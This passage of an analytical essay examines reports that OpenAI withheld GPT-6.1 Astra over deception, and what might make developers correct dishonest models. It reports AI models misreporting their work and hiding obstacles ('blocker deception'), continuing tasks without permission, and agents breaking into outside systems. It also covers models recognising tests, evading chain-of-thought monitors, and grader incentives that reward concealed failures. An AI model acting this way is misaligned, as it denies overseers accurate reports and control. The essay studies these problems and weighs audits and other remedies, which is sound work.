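Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short on tests of whether it follows human intentions. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, and continued tasks without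 asking permission.

A model's false report about its own work is closer to a lie than a wrong birthday, because the model usually has access to the true answer. The report can also be easier to check, because a tester can compare it with a log of the model's actions, while the landlady has no log of the tenant's past. But "deception" here describes what the model told people, and the test results don't show whether it meant to mislead them.

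Correcting such behaviour can make a model less useful. In an interview with the Journal, carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain said the company has to keep a model within its authority without making it lazy when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding laziness, so OpenAI gave up some improvements by withholding it.

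Internal testing was the direct reason OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The public had never used the model, so complaints about it can't have played a part. Reputation may still have made the company stricter, since the decision followed a summer of reports about misbehaving AI agents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were also both expected to offer shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That gave OpenAI a reason to avoid another scandal, but also to impress investors with a new model. It is hard to say how much reputation mattered without knowing what OpenAI would have done if nobody had heard about the earlier incidents.

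OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to look for the root cause, keep the same underlying model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The test result would then have led to a change in training.

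The next version gives some idea of whether it worked. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". For instance, an agent that couldn't open one of ten files might hand in a summary without mentioning that file.

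This is disappointing, but it doesn't show that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra achieved nothing. GPT-6.2 was compared with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still be more honest than the model OpenAI withheld. The delay also kept the withheld model's false reports from the public. But a developer can evidently find deception, give up a launch because of it, and seven weeks later release a successor that is in one respect less forthcoming than the model already on sale.

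The scores used in training could produce such omissions. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for work that looks complete, 0.4 for work with an admitted gap and −1 for work with a concealed gap that the grader finds. If the grader finds a share d of concealed gaps, concealing one earns 1 − 2d on average, which is more than 0.4 when d is below 0.3. A developer that rewards persistence without checking the work closely may therefore train the model to hide its failures. Nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-6.2.

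The evidence is better for the other fault, exceeding the user's instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the new model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when it isn't clear what the user wants. OpenAI may have trained it to do this because of the problems with GPT-6.1, but the guidance doesn't establish that.

### Behaving well in tests

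Tests can mislead a developer if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The same weakness affects gossipers who lie only when they don't notice anyone watching. A penalty imposed in tests that a model can recognise could teach it to be honest in those tests without changing its other answers. thezvi argues that if tests become more misleading over time, a new model with the same score as an old one has probably got worse. That suspicion is reasonable, but a model that recognises a test may still act the same way outside it.

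Ignoring this does the most harm when a developer relies on tests to decide where it can use a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that can stop a model even before the company's own staff use it. If the model behaves well only during the evaluation, the staff will be the first to encounter its false reports.

### When honesty loses customers

A developer will correct its model's false statements only if it expects to lose more by leaving them alone than by correcting them, and it may not expect that. Suppose 1,000 users receive a confident false answer, 100 of them check it, and 30 of those leave. Suppose another 1,000 receive "I don't know", and 80 of them move to a rival that gives them an answer. A company that looked only at these figures would conclude that it loses more customers by admitting ignorance than by giving false answers.

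This result could reverse over a longer period if users who gradually discovered false answers also told other people. Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it had given too much weight to people's immediate reactions to GPT-4o and too little to how their use of ChatGPT changes over time. But some users may never discover that an answer was false, or may prefer the pleasing version even when they suspect it, and the developer would not lose by satisfying them even in the long run.

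A falsehood can also benefit the developer. An assistant that overpraised its developer's other products would increase sales until enough buyers found out. Like the forager, a developer that expects to gain more than it loses has no reason to change. Training the assistant on a score based on sales would make the exaggeration worse.

Even a willing developer may be unable to correct a model it has released for download. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, can keep using it. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because ChatGPT runs on computers OpenAI controls. A speaker quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open model. An open model's developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch, and its reputation may keep suffering for answers it no longer controls.

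That prospect may make developers more careful beforehand. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, reports that OpenAI postponed a downloadable model for extra safety tests because it could not take the weights back. But these tests can't find faults that appear only in ordinary use, where many users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o.

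### Whether misconduct has cost developers customers

There is little public evidence that customers have left a developer because its models deceived people. The YouGov survey that showed users moving from ChatGPT to Gemini ended in July 2026, before September's news about government websites and GPT-6.1 Astra.

Investors don't seem to have deserted OpenAI either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing until the following year, but Bloomberg doesn't attribute the delay to misconduct. Anthropic had also reported security incidents, but it was days away from its own listing.

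Press reports about revenue can't settle the question. Reports that rely on unnamed sources are uncertain, and even an accurate total could hide a loss of customers. If demand for AI doubles while a tenth of existing customers leave in protest, revenue still rises. It would be better to compare the change in cancellations after a company disclosed that a model had deceived users with the change over the same period at a similar company that had nothing to disclose.

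Most of the publicised incidents also involved something other than false statements. Engadget lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum, among others. If customers left after reading about these, they may have done so because they feared what the agents would do rather than because they distrusted what the agents would say.

OpenAI must have lost some sales by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but perhaps not many. According to its list of releases, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the news broke, and advertised it as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. Customers who wanted a new model could buy Sol instead.

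In one early case, the loss fell on users instead. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research containing invented cases they believed were real. The fine gave lawyers a strong reason to check what a chatbot tells them, but it gave the developer a reason to improve the chatbot only if lawyers chose a more accurate product in response.

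Publicity can even penalise a company for finding and disclosing faults. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and reported that it had found deception, and the headlines linked its name with deceptive behaviour. A rival that never ran the tests would have had no such findings to report. Participants in Fonseca and Peters' experiment trusted gossipers least when they truthfully reported bad news. A developer that expects the same treatment has a reason not to look for faults, or not to disclose them.

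### Audits and other substitutes for reputation

Rules that apply to every developer could remove the advantage a developer gains by not looking. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. An independent auditor can verify what a lone user can't. An auditor with access to records of a model's work can check the model's reports against what it did, and the developer's public statements against both.

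An auditor could find common faults with a fairly small sample. If a model misreports its work in 1% of tasks, an auditor who checks 300 tasks has a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. But if the model recognises audits and misreports only 0.1% of the tasks in them, that chance falls to 26%. Auditors would therefore learn more from records of ordinary use than from specially arranged tests, provided they can examine the records without exposing users' private conversations.

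An audit's usefulness also depends on what the law requires the auditor to examine. An auditor who confirms only that a company followed its own safety plan learns little about whether its models answer truthfully if the plan doesn't cover that. OpenAI went from withholding one version of Astra to releasing the next in seven weeks, so a yearly audit would miss some versions unless it examined how the company trains and tests all of them. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may also be lenient for fear of losing a client, so the auditor may need oversight too.

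Incident databases keep a record of failures that outlasts any one product name. *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) is an entry in one such database, kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A buyer could use the database to look up a developer's past incidents. However, an AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the entry's classification is based on a news article.

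Courts can act more directly. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. If the court agreed, the company would have to respond even if its customers didn't mind. But the court would still depend on others to find out whether the models told the truth.

| Substitute | What it could supply | What would still be missing |
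|---|---|---|
| Developer's published test results | News of faults before users meet them | A check by someone outside the company |
| Incident database | A record that survives a change of model or name | Independent evidence, and any penalty |
| Required audit | Verification, under the same rules for every developer | A penalty, unless the law or customers act on the findings |
| Court-ordered oversight | The power to stop training | Routine detection of false statements |
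| Fine for a professional who relies on false answers | A reason to check them | A direct loss for the developer |

Combining these measures would help more than strengthening any one of them. An audit that finds frequent false reports could enter a public record, affect which models businesses buy, and give a regulator grounds to act. The developer would then have a reason to change how it scores answers in training. But an auditor who samples a few hundred tasks is unlikely to come across the landlady's conversation. The tenant would benefit only if the developer's changes made such accusations rarer, and he would still need a way to learn of the one against him and have it corrected.
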